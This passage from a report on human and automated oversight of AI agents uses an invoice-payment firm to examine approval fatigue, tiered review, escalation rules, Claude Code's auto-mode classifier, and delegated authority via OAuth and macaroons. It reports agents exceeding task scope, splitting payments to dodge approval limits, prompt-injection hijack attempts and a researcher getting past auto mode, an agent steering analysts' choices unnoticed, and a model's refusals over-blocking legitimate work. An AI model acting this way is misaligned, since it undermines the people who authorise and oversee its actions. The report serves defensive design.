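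Another obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred, and argues that designers should treat human attention as a limited budget. Yan's experiment suggests that fewer prompts aren't enough on their own. In one group, a model handled eight routine actions and left the person to decide on ten, including all seven that went beyond the task. This group blocked 53.9% of those seven, slightly less than the group that reviewed all 18 actions.

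Another group in Yan's experiment wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still saw about 11 prompts each. They approved 67% of the improper actions that came up in prompts, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of improper actions. Of the 148 improper actions that went ahead, people had explicitly approved 133, yet people in all the groups reported feeling in control.

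Perhaps people who had written rules assumed that the rules had already removed the worst requests. The experiment doesn't establish this, and some of the rule-writers joined later without random assignment. Participants finished the whole study in about 11 minutes, so they had little time to get tired. Fewer prompts might help much more over a full working day.

Anthropic's experiment gives a rough upper limit on what a firm could gain from breaks and rotation. A fresh reviewer who caught 17% of dangerous commands instead of 5% would catch more than three times as many, but would still miss about five in six. Adding reviewers also takes staff time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. The case for regular practice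 without AI rests mainly on experience with other kinds of automation, since an experiment lasting minutes can't show whether someone keeps a skill for years.

One objection to the proposals of Mitchell and colleagues is that users will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people pages to judge, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Experienced users do interrupt their agents more often, which suggests some adaptation, but this is little evidence that they interrupt at the right moments.

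Hossain and colleagues found that better displays prevented many unsafe approvals, but far from all of them. This partly supports the view that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. It also supports Mitchell and colleagues, who agree that these help but point out that a tired person may not read them and that an explanation can mislead.

The remaining objection is that well-aligned AI won't need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, that existing rules already require human oversight, and that training on human preferences depends on the judgment of people whose attention is declining. But human review can lose its importance as a safeguard even if the agent isn't perfectly aligned, because a separate automated check may catch more than a person does, as it did in Anthropic's experiment. Mitchell and colleagues want such checks to supplement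 human review. Anthropic has made the automated check the default, though it still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### What an approval is worth

The value of approval as a safeguard depends on how much more often people approve good requests than bad ones:

odds that an approved request is bad = odds before review × (share of bad requests approved ÷ share of good requests approved)

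Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. If a reviewer approves 97% of safe ones, close to the rate in ordinary use, review lowers the odds that an approved command is dangerous by only 11%. If one payment in 1,000 is bad before review, about one in 1,120 approved payments is bad. With the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people approved 24.2% of unsafe requests and 85.8% of safe ones. Those rates would reduce the risk to about one in 3,500. That would be worth having, but the firm would have to deal with about 280 wrongly refused payments a month.

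The invoice firm should therefore treat the finance manager's approval as one modest safeguard among several, and shouldn't relax the rule that code pays only accounts in the supplier register. She is more useful for checking things that code can't, such as whether the firm ordered a second delivery of paper in the same week.

Her approval is much more useful as evidence of who authorised a payment. Her signature on the exact amount and account shows that she gave permission, even if she looked at the card for only a second. It can't show that she made up her own mind. Whether it is fair to blame her if she had no real chance to check is a separate question.

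In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far an agent can influence an expert's decisions. They asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a programme with the help of a coding agent. Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment* that the programme gave advice to farmers in a fictional cooperative, and that the analysts had to make choices such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. Both options were reasonable each time. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip decided which one the agent would favour.

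On the four analytical choices, the analysts went along with the agent 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. More than half later said the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. The agent's preference also made them much more likely to abandon a side they had already taken, so asking reviewers to record their own view first may protect them less than Mitchell and colleagues hope.

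Both options were defensible, so the analysts weren't necessarily wrong to agree, and the trial doesn't show that they would have accepted a bad payment. But it does show that even an expert's sincere account of a decision can leave out what influenced it. If the model recommends paying one of two disputed invoices and the finance manager agrees, her signature identifies who approved the payment. To find out how the firm chose that invoice, an investigator would also need the model's recommendation and whatever she had decided before reading it.

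## Deciding which actions a person must approve

A manager who has to approve 2,000 payments a month probably won't read most of them carefully. The invoice firm can use her time better by deciding in advance which payments a person must approve. The rest can go ahead under a standing permission, in which an identified person sets a rule and every payment that fits it goes out without individual approval.

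### Sorting actions into tiers

The firm first lists everything the executor can do and describes each action by its effect. "Update supplier record" could mean correcting a phone number or changing where payments go, and the firm should treat those differently. It then considers each action's reversibility, potential harm, exposure to outsiders and novelty.

An action is reversible if the firm can undo it alone. The firm can restore a deleted draft from a backup, but it needs the bank or the recipient to return a payment. Some cases are in between, such as a duplicate payment to a regular supplier, who will usually deduct it from the next invoice.

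When estimating harm, the firm should assume the worst values its code would accept. Anthropic graded coding sessions on a scale from 0, for something like overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible company-wide damage such as leaking all of a company's source code. The invoice firm could write a similar scale in euros.

An action can involve outsiders because a stranger wrote the text that the payment details came from, or because it sends money, data or messages out of the firm. Paying an account number that arrived by email involves outsiders in both ways. Novelty also matters because the firm's past error rates are evidence only about kinds of payment it has made many times.

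The answer that indicates the most risk should decide the tier. If the firm averaged the answers, it might rate a small payment to a stranger's account as fairly safe. Code should assign the tier from the supplier register and the purchase order, because text in an invoice could cause a model to assign a lower tier.

| Tier | Payments | Number a month | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing permission | Up to €6,000 to a known supplier whose account hasn't changed for 90 days, matching the order and delivery note | 1,700 | Code checks the conditions |
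| One review | Larger amounts, mismatches and unfamiliar kinds of purchase | 260 | One person spends 3 minutes |
| Two reviews | New or recently changed bank details | 40 | Two people spend 10 minutes each, and one phones the supplier |
| Never | Any account missing from the supplier register | None | The executor refuses, whoever asks |

Reviewing every payment for three minutes would take 100 hours a month. With these tiers, review takes about 26 hours. The 260 single reviews take 13 hours, and the 80 longer ones, which cover 2% of the payments, take 13 hours and 20 minutes.

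### A rule for when to ask

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a short rule for when an agent should stop and ask a person:

escalate if p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or its cost > B

Here p is the estimated probability of success, τ is a confidence threshold and B is the most the agent may spend by itself. Any one of these conditions is enough.

Roitman's examples of irreversible actions include purchases, so if the rule is read literally, the finance manager would have to approve all 2,000 payments. The firm has to separate the payments it could probably recover from those it couldn't. The rule also has no condition for exposure to outsiders or for novelty.

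Costs can determine the threshold for asking a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that the cheapest policy is to ask whenever p, the probability that the action is correct, is below 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error). If a reviewer costs €40 an hour, a three-minute review costs €2. The threshold is then 1 − 2/8,400, or 99.98%, for a payment that could lose €8,400, and 99% for an error that would cost €200.

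This calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption and sets the threshold for a finished piece of work at the reviewer's reliability minus the ratio of the two costs. If the reviewer is right 95% of the time, the threshold for the €8,400 payment falls to just under 95%. An unreliable reviewer is therefore a reason to ask less often and spend the money on other checks.

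### Why the model's confidence is a poor trigger

The confidence condition is only as reliable as the estimate of p, which an agent often gets from a model's stated confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. In 66% of the combinations of model and test condition, the model overestimated its accuracy. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy was 80%, close to the true figure of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low for some groups of cases and up to 27 points too high for others.

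The models also had different thresholds for acting without asking a person. Some were as likely to act as to ask when their accuracy was about 54%, while others were still more likely to ask at over 90%. Size and model family didn't predict these thresholds, so a firm that replaces its model may change its escalation policy without meaning to.

Agents show the same overconfidence on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents that succeeded on 22% to 35% of coding tasks all overestimated their chances. *Blind Spots* (2026) found gaps of 13 to 41 percentage points between predicted and actual success on command-line tasks, with smaller models generally doing worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model was overconfident, though the gap appeared to be shrinking in successive Claude models. All of these estimates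 are far less precise than a threshold of 99.98% requires.

Fraud makes the problem worse, because a good forgery contains nothing that would lower the model's confidence score. A smudged but genuine invoice may score lower than a perfect fake.

Measured error rates are a better basis. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained one model to work through the costs step by step. It made almost no mistakes about when to refer a case to a person, as long as the prompt included its accuracy for that kind of case. Without that figure, it used an invented one, and about 84% of its decisions were correct. The firm can calculate such figures from its own past invoices. It can still send a payment to a person when the model's confidence is low, but high confidence should never exempt a payment from a review it would otherwise need.

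### What an hour of review is worth

A simple formula helps the firm decide where to spend review time:

expected undetected loss = number of actions × error rate × share missed × loss per error

If nobody reviews a payment, the share missed is 100%. Suppose the firm's records suggest these figures for one month:

| Tier | Payments | Error rate | Loss per error | Expected loss without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
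| Standing permission | 1,700 | 0.1% | €200 | €340 |
| One review | 260 | 2% | €1,000 | €5,200 |
| Two reviews | 40 | 5% | €8,400 | €16,800 |

Reviewing the 260 payments takes 13 hours and could prevent at most €5,200 of losses, or €400 an hour. A reviewer who misses a quarter of the errors prevents €300 an hour. Repeating the calculation for each tier shows how the best use of review time depends on the share of errors missed. The best result in the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues was a miss rate close to 25%. Anthropic's testers had a miss rate of 86%, and of 95% late in their sessions.

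| Share missed | Routine payments | The 260 payments | New bank details, first review | New bank details, second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | €3 an hour | €300 | €1,890 | €473 |
| 86% | €0.56 | €56 | €353 | €303 |
| 95% | €0.20 | €20 | €126 | €120 |

At €40 an hour, careful reviewers easily cover their cost on everything except routine payments. If reviewers miss 86% of errors, checking the 260 payments barely covers its cost. If they miss 95%, it loses money, and the firm should spend those 13 hours on the new bank details or find a better check. The last column applies only if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. Two people shown the same forged letter may both believe it, so one of them should phone the supplier instead.

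If reviewers miss 25% of errors, the expected loss is €2,690 a month with the tiers and €5,585 with a single review of every payment. On these figures, reviewing everything once would do better only if reviewers missed fewer than about 2% of errors. The comparison also understates the advantage of the tiers, because it assumes that people are as careful with 2,000 payments as with 300.

The least reliable figure is the 0.1% error rate for routine payments. If the true rate were 2%, careful review of those payments would save €60 an hour, and the standing permission would be a mistake.

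### Replacing individual approval

The firm can check that number by sampling payments afterwards. If someone examines n randomly chosen payments and finds no errors, the firm can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. Checking 100 payments takes five hours and, if none has an error, rules out rates above 3% at that confidence level. Confirming a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 payments, which is nearly two months of all payments in the tier. Sampling can show that a standing permission is letting through many errors, but it will miss most individual errors and find the others only after the money has been sent.

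Code can enforce a policy before a payment goes out if someone can state the policy in terms of facts that code can check. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules that programmers write for Claude Code in plain language with the product's built-in controls. An automated count found that the controls could cover 16.6% of the rules, and human checkers found even that figure too high. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, which permission patterns don't inspect. The invoice firm can turn "pay only for goods we ordered" into a comparison with the purchase order, but it can't turn "query anything that looks odd" into a similar check.

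A person can also approve a plan instead of each step. In Claude Code's plan mode, described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent can read files and investigate but can't edit anything until the user approves its plan. For the invoice firm, the plan might be Friday's payment run. If it lists every amount and account, approving it authorizes each payment, though the manager may not read them all. If the plan is only "pay this week's invoices", it is a standing permission that lasts a day. Roitman notes that agents often revise a plan when a step fails. The revised plan needs new approval, because the manager hasn't seen it.

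Another possibility is to approve an action's effects before making them permanent. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, point out that the same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a script it calls. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy, gives a second model a short report of what changed, and then keeps or reverses the result. On tasks with harm hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper and at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1% of the harmless versions. The six systems included auto mode, but it ran on other companies' models instead of Anthropic's, so this wasn't a test of the product as sold. Caper's method suits changes to files and databases, but it can't test a bank payment in advance, because nobody can reverse the payment once it has left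 the isolated copy.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

The remaining substitute is an automated reviewer. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 auto mode was the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan, while scripted runs started in manual mode. Auto mode combines fixed rules with a classifier, and Anthropic documents the order in which it applies them.

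| Order | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deny rules | Block the action, in every mode |
| 2 | Ask rules | Always prompt a person |
| 3 | Read-only tools, narrow allow rules and ordinary edits inside the project | Run without the classifier |
| 4 | Classifier, quick stage | Allows what looks safe and passes on the rest |
| 5 | Classifier, reasoning stage | Allows or blocks |

The classifier applies its rules in order, starting with hard denials, which no user request can override. The built-in hard denial blocks sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Soft denials block destructive actions unless a written exception or an explicit request permits them. For example, the agent may overwrite a shared project history if the user tells it to do so on a named branch, but not if the user only says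 "Clean up the repo".

Anthropic lets the classifier read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. The quick stage alone missed 6.6% of a set of real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the reasoning stage removed nearly all the unnecessary blocks but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to the action.

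When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. A scripted run with nobody to ask stops instead. The limit matters because each retry is another chance for the classifier to miss a dangerous action. If it missed each dangerous attempt 17% of the time, independently of the others, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of three attempts got through.

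Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes by hand matches what some customers do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each tool call by hand when he works on live systems. At Garner Health, a manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Both kept a person involved for actions that were hard to undo or reached other people.

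### Tests of auto mode

Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models in auto mode through prompt injection, and none succeeded. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that a security researcher got past auto mode later that summer in most of a small number of runs. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package that the agent installs during an ordinary task. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

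Ji and colleagues, who are independent researchers, found many more failures when they gave Claude Code innocent tasks with an unclear target or scope. Auto mode let most of the excessive actions through. More than a third of all actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because they were edits to files inside the project. The researchers chose ambiguous tasks deliberately, so their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's lower miss rate in ordinary use.

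Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to test auto mode and two competitors, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. All three approved more than half of the actions that exceeded their authorization. Using stronger models didn't reliably reduce these approvals. One newer Claude model seemed to, but only because it refused to answer the reasoning-stage questions. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so the model also blocked many legitimate actions.

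The main cause was missing information. Of the 143 excessive actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool's output, such as a rule that the user could delete only their own files. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating which environment, owner and component the task covered. On the same actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and unnecessary blocks also fell. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence, they proposed no excessive actions in 384 runs. The sentences were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a busy user would probably leave something out.

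Codex also made a different kind of mistake. In one run with the added sentence, it approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the damage would be small or reversible. Low risk can be a good reason to grant permission, but it doesn't show that anyone has granted it.

### Who authorised what a machine approved?

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives a typical breakdown of 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no review. An automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In three of those seven cases Codex stopped to ask the user, so a person decided on three of the 10,000 actions.

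One view is that authority remains traceable, because someone chose the policy and the machine only applied it. Businesses already work this way. For example, a customer who sets up a direct debit authorises future electricity payments without knowing the amounts. The Gusto engineer similarly says of his own position that "you're still responsible for what happens."

The opposing view is that nobody decided on the action. The user who turned on auto mode may not have imagined it, and the classifier has no authority of its own to give. Some evidence for this comes from Yang and colleagues, who submitted the same 24 excessive actions to Claude Code's checker three times under the original requests. It approved 13, then 10, then 16. If the checker can reach different decisions on the same action under the same policy, the policy alone doesn't explain why the action went ahead.

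It can also be hard to tell who set the policy. Claude Code combines Anthropic's default rules with those of the organisation and the individual developer, and a developer's exception can override an organisation's soft denial. A setup command can have Claude Code draft some of the entries, which the user accepts or discards as a whole. To set a limit that developers can't override, an organisation has to use a deny rule in its managed settings.

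The first view is convincing when code applies a precise rule, because anyone can check later whether the payment fitted the rule. With a classifier, the view holds only if the person's permission is clear enough for someone else to judge whether it covered the action. For the 132 actions whose limits nobody had written down, an investigator could trace the policy to its author and still not learn whether the author had permitted the action.

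A standing permission at the invoice firm could meet that condition by recording the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person granting it | Helen Marsh, finance manager, under the directors' authorisation |
| Program that may use it | The invoice workflow, release 5.3 |
| Action | One payment in euros from the firm's main account |
| Conditions | The account is in the supplier register and hasn't changed for 90 days, and the amount matches the order and delivery note |
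| Limits | €6,000 a payment, €10,000 a supplier in any 30 days, €1.5 million in total in any 30 days |
| Exceptions | Disputed invoices, and suppliers that belong to employees |
| Dates | 1 January to 31 March |
| If a condition fails | A person reviews the payment |
| Version | 8, replacing version 7 |

The expiry date makes the manager reconsider the rule every three months, ideally after reviewing the sampling results. If a classifier applies any part of the permission, the record must also include the classifier's version and full instructions, since a change to either can change what the classifier approves.

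### Splitting a large action into small ones

A limit on each payment does little by itself. Someone who wants €18,000 from the firm can send four invoices for €4,500, each below the €6,000 limit. An agent might also split a payment without dishonest intent, because smaller payments let it finish the job without stopping for approval.

The limit per supplier deals with this. The first two payments total €9,000, and the third would exceed €10,000, so it goes to a person. The limit should cover any 30-day period rather than a calendar month, or a supplier could receive €10,000 on 31 January and another €10,000 the next day. The firm should also add up payments by bank account, in case one fraudster has registered as several suppliers. Before sending a payment, the executor has to reserve its amount against each limit. Otherwise, if it processes two payments at once, both could use the same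 remaining €1,000.

Splitting can also hide an action that doesn't involve money. Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of joined commands as one action, and if an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is supposed to evaluate what the script does. Fixed rules are easier to get around. For example, a rule that requires approval for commands beginning with "git push", which uploads code to a shared project, doesn't match the same command with an option between "git" and "push". The invoice firm should therefore base its limits on effects, such as how many supplier records have changed this week, regardless of which commands changed them.

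Some harmful sequences contain no repeated action to count. A fraudster might get a clerk to change a supplier's phone number in January and its bank account in February. When the new account triggers two reviews, the reviewer who phones to check it will reach the fraudster. The reviewers therefore need to see every recent change to the supplier's record and call a number the firm had before those changes.

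## Passing authority through chains of agents and tools

A standing permission names the program that may use it, so the executor has to know which program is making the request and on whose behalf. This is easy while the invoice firm has one workflow, but it gets harder when the firm adds agents for expenses and contracts, and those agents call other agents and tools. At each new connection, the firm can lose track of the person who authorised the work.

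### How authority gets lost

A service account is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. If all of a firm's agents share one, the log can't show which of them acted. The account also needs every permission that any of the agents needs, so an expenses agent can edit the supplier register even though nobody decided it should.

Agents can also use a person's login. NIST describes employees who run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, which is convenient but lets the agent do anything the employee can. A clerk who wants help with one invoice might give an agent access to her email and the payroll files, along with the ability to make any payment she is allowed to make. An agent that clicks through websites in her browser has much the same access, and those sites can hardly tell its clicks from hers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper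 for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, points out that such agents bypass the controls on a service's programming interface.

Sub-agents often inherit all the permissions of the agent above them. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a sub-agent that only has to summarise documents and so should not receive permission to change them. The main agent usually passes on a shortened description of the task. If the developer forwards the same credential at each step, the last agent in the chain may have full access but only a vague idea of what the person wanted.

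### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described a similar failure in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare sold time on its computers, where customers could use a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler saved usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write to files there. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

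The operating system applied its rules correctly. The compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and could not specify which authority it was using when it opened a file.

An agent that reads a supplier's invoice under a clerk's login is in the same position. If the invoice contains a request to change the supplier's bank details and the agent obeys, it uses the clerk's authority to make a change the supplier has no right to make.

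Surapani and colleagues point out that agents make the problem harder in some ways. Any sentence in a document might influence a model, whereas Hardy's customer had to put the filename in a particular place. The same sentence may also work one time and fail another, because a model's output is partly random. And the permissions may come from several people and companies, while Hardy's compiler ran on one computer.

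Hardy's solution was to use what computer scientists call a capability, which combines the name of a file with permission to use it. A customer who wants debugging output would give the compiler a capability for one file. The customer has no capability for the billing file, so they couldn't pass one to the compiler. In the same way, the firm could give an agent a reference that permits only a payment to Calder Paper's registered account. Someone writing an invoice could still put any account number on it, but they couldn't supply a valid reference.

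This removes the confusion instead of trying to detect it, but it works only if the agent has no broader login to fall back on. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces this from the user down to the last tool.

### An identity for each agent

To delegate a limited task to an agent, a firm must be able to distinguish that agent from others. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping a record of each agent's owner, permitted tools and data, and whether it may create sub-agents. The record also marks the agent as registered, active, suspended or retired. The firm keeps retired agents' records so that an investigator can still find out who was responsible for each agent.

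The record also needs to change when the agent's tools change. An agent that could only read a calendar can do far more once it gains a payment tool, even if nobody has changed its code. Surapani and colleagues would require a new approval when an agent gains a tool like this.

A new agent has to prove its identity before it can ask for any credentials, but it starts with no way to do so. The system that starts the agent can vouch for it. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs, works this way and uses short-lived credentials that the system replaces automatically. The initial identity should only let the agent request authority for a task. South notes that this method depends on controlling the computers involved, so another company cannot check it directly.

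When a firm removes an agent, it has to delete the agent's access everywhere, not just cancel its current credentials. South warns that a compromised agent may keep its registration and its entries in other systems' access lists, which an attacker could use later. The firm still keeps the historical record.

### A token that names the person and the agent

OAuth is the standard behind the screens where users choose whether to let an app read their calendar. If the user agrees, an authorisation server gives the app a token with limited permissions, so the app never needs the user's password.

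If an agent's token names only the user, the agent is impersonating the user, and the service can't tell them apart. South recommends tokens that name both. In a common format, the "sub" field identifies the user who delegated the authority and the "act" field identifies the agent using it. The service can then apply different rules to the user and the agent, and record which of them acted.

Suppose the invoice firm lets a clerk, Priya Shah, pay sterling invoices of up to £10,000. She asks an agent to pay Calder Paper's £4,180 invoice, and the agent uses a sub-agent to check the supplier's details. With OAuth token exchange, an extension for trading one token for another, the process could work like this:

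1. Priya logs in and confirms the task.
2. The authorisation server issues a token that names her and the payment agent.
3. The payment agent sends this token back and asks for a narrower one for the sub-agent.
4. The server checks that the request doesn't exceed the first token, then issues the second.
5. The supplier register checks the second token before it answers the sub-agent.

| | Payment agent's token | Sub-agent's token |
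|---|---|---|
| Person | Priya Shah | Priya Shah |
| Program acting | Payment agent | Supplier checker, called by the payment agent |
| Services that accept it | Supplier register and executor | Supplier register |
| Permitted actions | Read register entry 317, and pay £4,180.00 once to the account in it for invoice CP-2291 | Read register entry 317 |
| Expires | 17:00 | 10:20 |

The executor still holds the bank key and applies its usual checks. If hidden text in the invoice causes the sub-agent to request a payment, the executor rejects the request because the sub-agent's token permits only reading.

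Token exchange doesn't guarantee that permissions shrink. The authorisation server has to narrow them in step 4, and a badly configured one could issue a token as broad as the original. After several exchanges, the token can list the earlier agents in the chain. But the standard requires services to base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current agent, so the list is useful mainly to investigators.

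### Calculating the effective authority

Priya may pay up to £10,000, but company policy limits any agent to £5,000, and her task covers one invoice for £4,180. The agent should be able to do only what all three permit:

effective authority = what Priya may do ∩ what policy lets the agent do ∩ what the task requires

The symbol ∩ means the intersection of two sets, or what they have in common. Here the intersection is authority to make one payment of £4,180 to Calder Paper for invoice CP-2291. A sub-agent may receive all or part of this authority but never more. A shared service account instead combines the permissions of everyone who uses it.

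Taking the lowest of the three amounts can give the wrong answer. If the invoice were for £6,200, the lowest limit would be £5,000, and an agent might pay £5,000 of it. But the task permits only a payment of £6,200, which the policy forbids, so the intersection is empty and the agent has no authority to pay anything.

Narrowing the scope at each step also doesn't limit the total paid. Suppose the payment agent creates two sub-agents and gives each a token for one payment of £4,180. Neither token permits more than the agent's own, but together the sub-agents could pay Calder Paper £8,360. The executor has to count both payments against Priya's original permission, as it does with single-use approvals.

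The calculation is harder when the task is vague. "Sort out the Calder Paper problem" doesn't define a set of payments. South suggests using AI to translate such an instruction into precise rules that ordinary software then enforces. A research system called PAuth works out in advance which tool calls a task should need. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reports that PAuth completed every harmless task in its tests and raised a warning for every injected attack. Surapani and colleagues warn that an ambiguous task can lead to the wrong limits, and a manipulated prompt to limits that are too broad. Priya should therefore see the precise rules before the agent starts, because they are what she is authorising.

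It is also unclear whose authority counts when an agent serves a group. If Priya and the finance manager share a chat with an agent, the manager's permission might let the agent retrieve payroll figures that Priya then reads. South found no widely used protocol for this situation and advises matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output. In a shared chat, the agent could then retrieve only what the person with the least access is allowed to see.

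### Macaroons

Asking an authorisation server for every new token takes time and requires the server to be available. Macaroons avoid this by letting anyone who has a token add restrictions to it. They use a keyed hash, which combines a secret key with some text to produce a short code that nobody can calculate without the key.

Suppose the executor issues a macaroon to the payment agent. It starts with a secret key K and an identifier, and each restriction produces a new code:

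s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most £5,000")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only invoice CP-2291")

HMAC is a standard keyed hash. The agent receives the identifier, the list of restrictions and the latest code, s₂. It can add another restriction by calculating s₃ from s₂. It can't remove the invoice restriction, because it would need s₁, which nobody can feasibly calculate from s₂. The executor knows K, so it can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches. It must also reject any request containing a restriction it doesn't recognise.

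Macaroons have a serious gap for tracing authority, because anyone who has one can add restrictions and the codes don't show who added them. Surapani and colleagues rate capability systems, including macaroons, as complete for narrowing permissions within their intended scope, but find that these systems do nothing to identify the chain of people and programs. The researchers give OAuth nearly the opposite ratings.

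Some newer designs try to do both. Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens add each agent's identity and a narrower scope to a growing chain. Tallam reports that in their designer's tests, the tokens took 0.049 milliseconds to check and resisted all 600 attempted attacks. This suggests the cryptography is fast enough, but Surapani and colleagues found only early work on these tokens, within single organisations.

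### What each credential proves

| Credential | What a valid one shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Static API key | The caller has the key | Who the caller is, or whose task this is |
| OpenID Connect login | The user has logged in | That the user permitted this action |
| SPIFFE identity | Which program is calling | Which person it is acting for |
| Token tied to a private key | The caller also has that key, so a stolen copy of the token is useless alone | That the model chose the action for the right reason |
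| Delegated OAuth token | Which user and agent are involved, if the issuer names both | That this call is part of the user's task |
| Macaroon | The issuer granted the authority, and these restrictions apply | Who added the restrictions, or who is using it |

A firm can combine several of these. The payment agent could have a SPIFFE identity, a delegated token for Priya's task and a private key without which a stolen copy of the token would be useless. These would show that Priya had permitted the payment, but not that she wanted it.

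Cancelling delegated authority is difficult too. If Priya withdraws her permission, the authorisation server can stop issuing tokens, but some services will accept existing ones until they expire. The problem is worse with macaroons, because agents may have passed on restricted copies without telling the issuer. South describes standards for sending cancellation notices between services, but these work only if every service in the chain supports them.

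Short expiry times help less with fast software. An agent that makes five calls a second could make 3,000 calls before a ten-minute token expires, even if its permission is withdrawn just after it receives the token. If the token permits only ten calls, the agent can make no more than ten, however fast it works. Tallam cites research by Parakhin in which limits of this kind reduced unauthorised operations by a factor of 120. But these limits work well only if the estimate of how many calls a task needs is accurate, and a single permitted call can still send the wrong payment.

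### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) originally had no authentication, according to South. Its developers later adopted OAuth 2.1, a revision of OAuth that protects against interception of the code an app exchanges for a token. When Booth and colleagues wrote NIST's concept paper in February 2026, OAuth was MCP's main authorisation method, and version 2.1 was still a draft.

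OAuth protects the connection between the AI application and an MCP server, the program that makes a tool available. But the server usually has to log in to another service to do the work, and in October 2025 South found that the protocol didn't yet fully standardise that second connection. Suppose Priya's agent connects to an MCP server for the firm's accounting system. The server may check her token and then log in to the accounting system with one powerful key that it uses for everybody. It would then act for Priya with its own authority, as Hardy's compiler did for its users.

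South also criticises automatic client registration, which let any program obtain credentials from a server without identifying a developer or company. The server could therefore tell clients apart without knowing who was responsible for them. One proposal is for each client to publish its details at a web address that the server can check.

A firm that buys an MCP server should therefore ask how the server logs in to the service behind it, and whether that service receives the user's name. A server that "supports OAuth" may use it only for the client's connection to the server, not for the server's own login to the service.

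### Standards in late 2026

In August 2026, NIST said that organisations could already use short-lived tokens with narrow permissions that only the intended service accepts. OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE provide much of the foundation. The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests lets a token specify details such as one payment's amount and recipient, where an older token might list only "payments". AuthZEN provides a common way for a gateway to check with a separate policy service whether to permit an action.

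The standards for longer chains are less settled. According to NIST, WIMSE, which concerns the identity of programs running across several systems, is still emerging. Transaction Tokens is a specification for carrying details of a person's authorisation through a chain of calls, and NIST says ways to ensure that authority narrows with each delegation are still being explored. The FIDO Alliance's work on credentials that link agents to users is in its early phases.

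At the start of NIST's project, Booth and colleagues asked what information an agent's identity should include and whether that identity should last longer than one task. They asked how to give an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and how it might prove its authority for a particular action or convey what it intends to do. They also asked how permissions should change when an agent gains new tools, and whether a user may see an answer that combines data from several sources.

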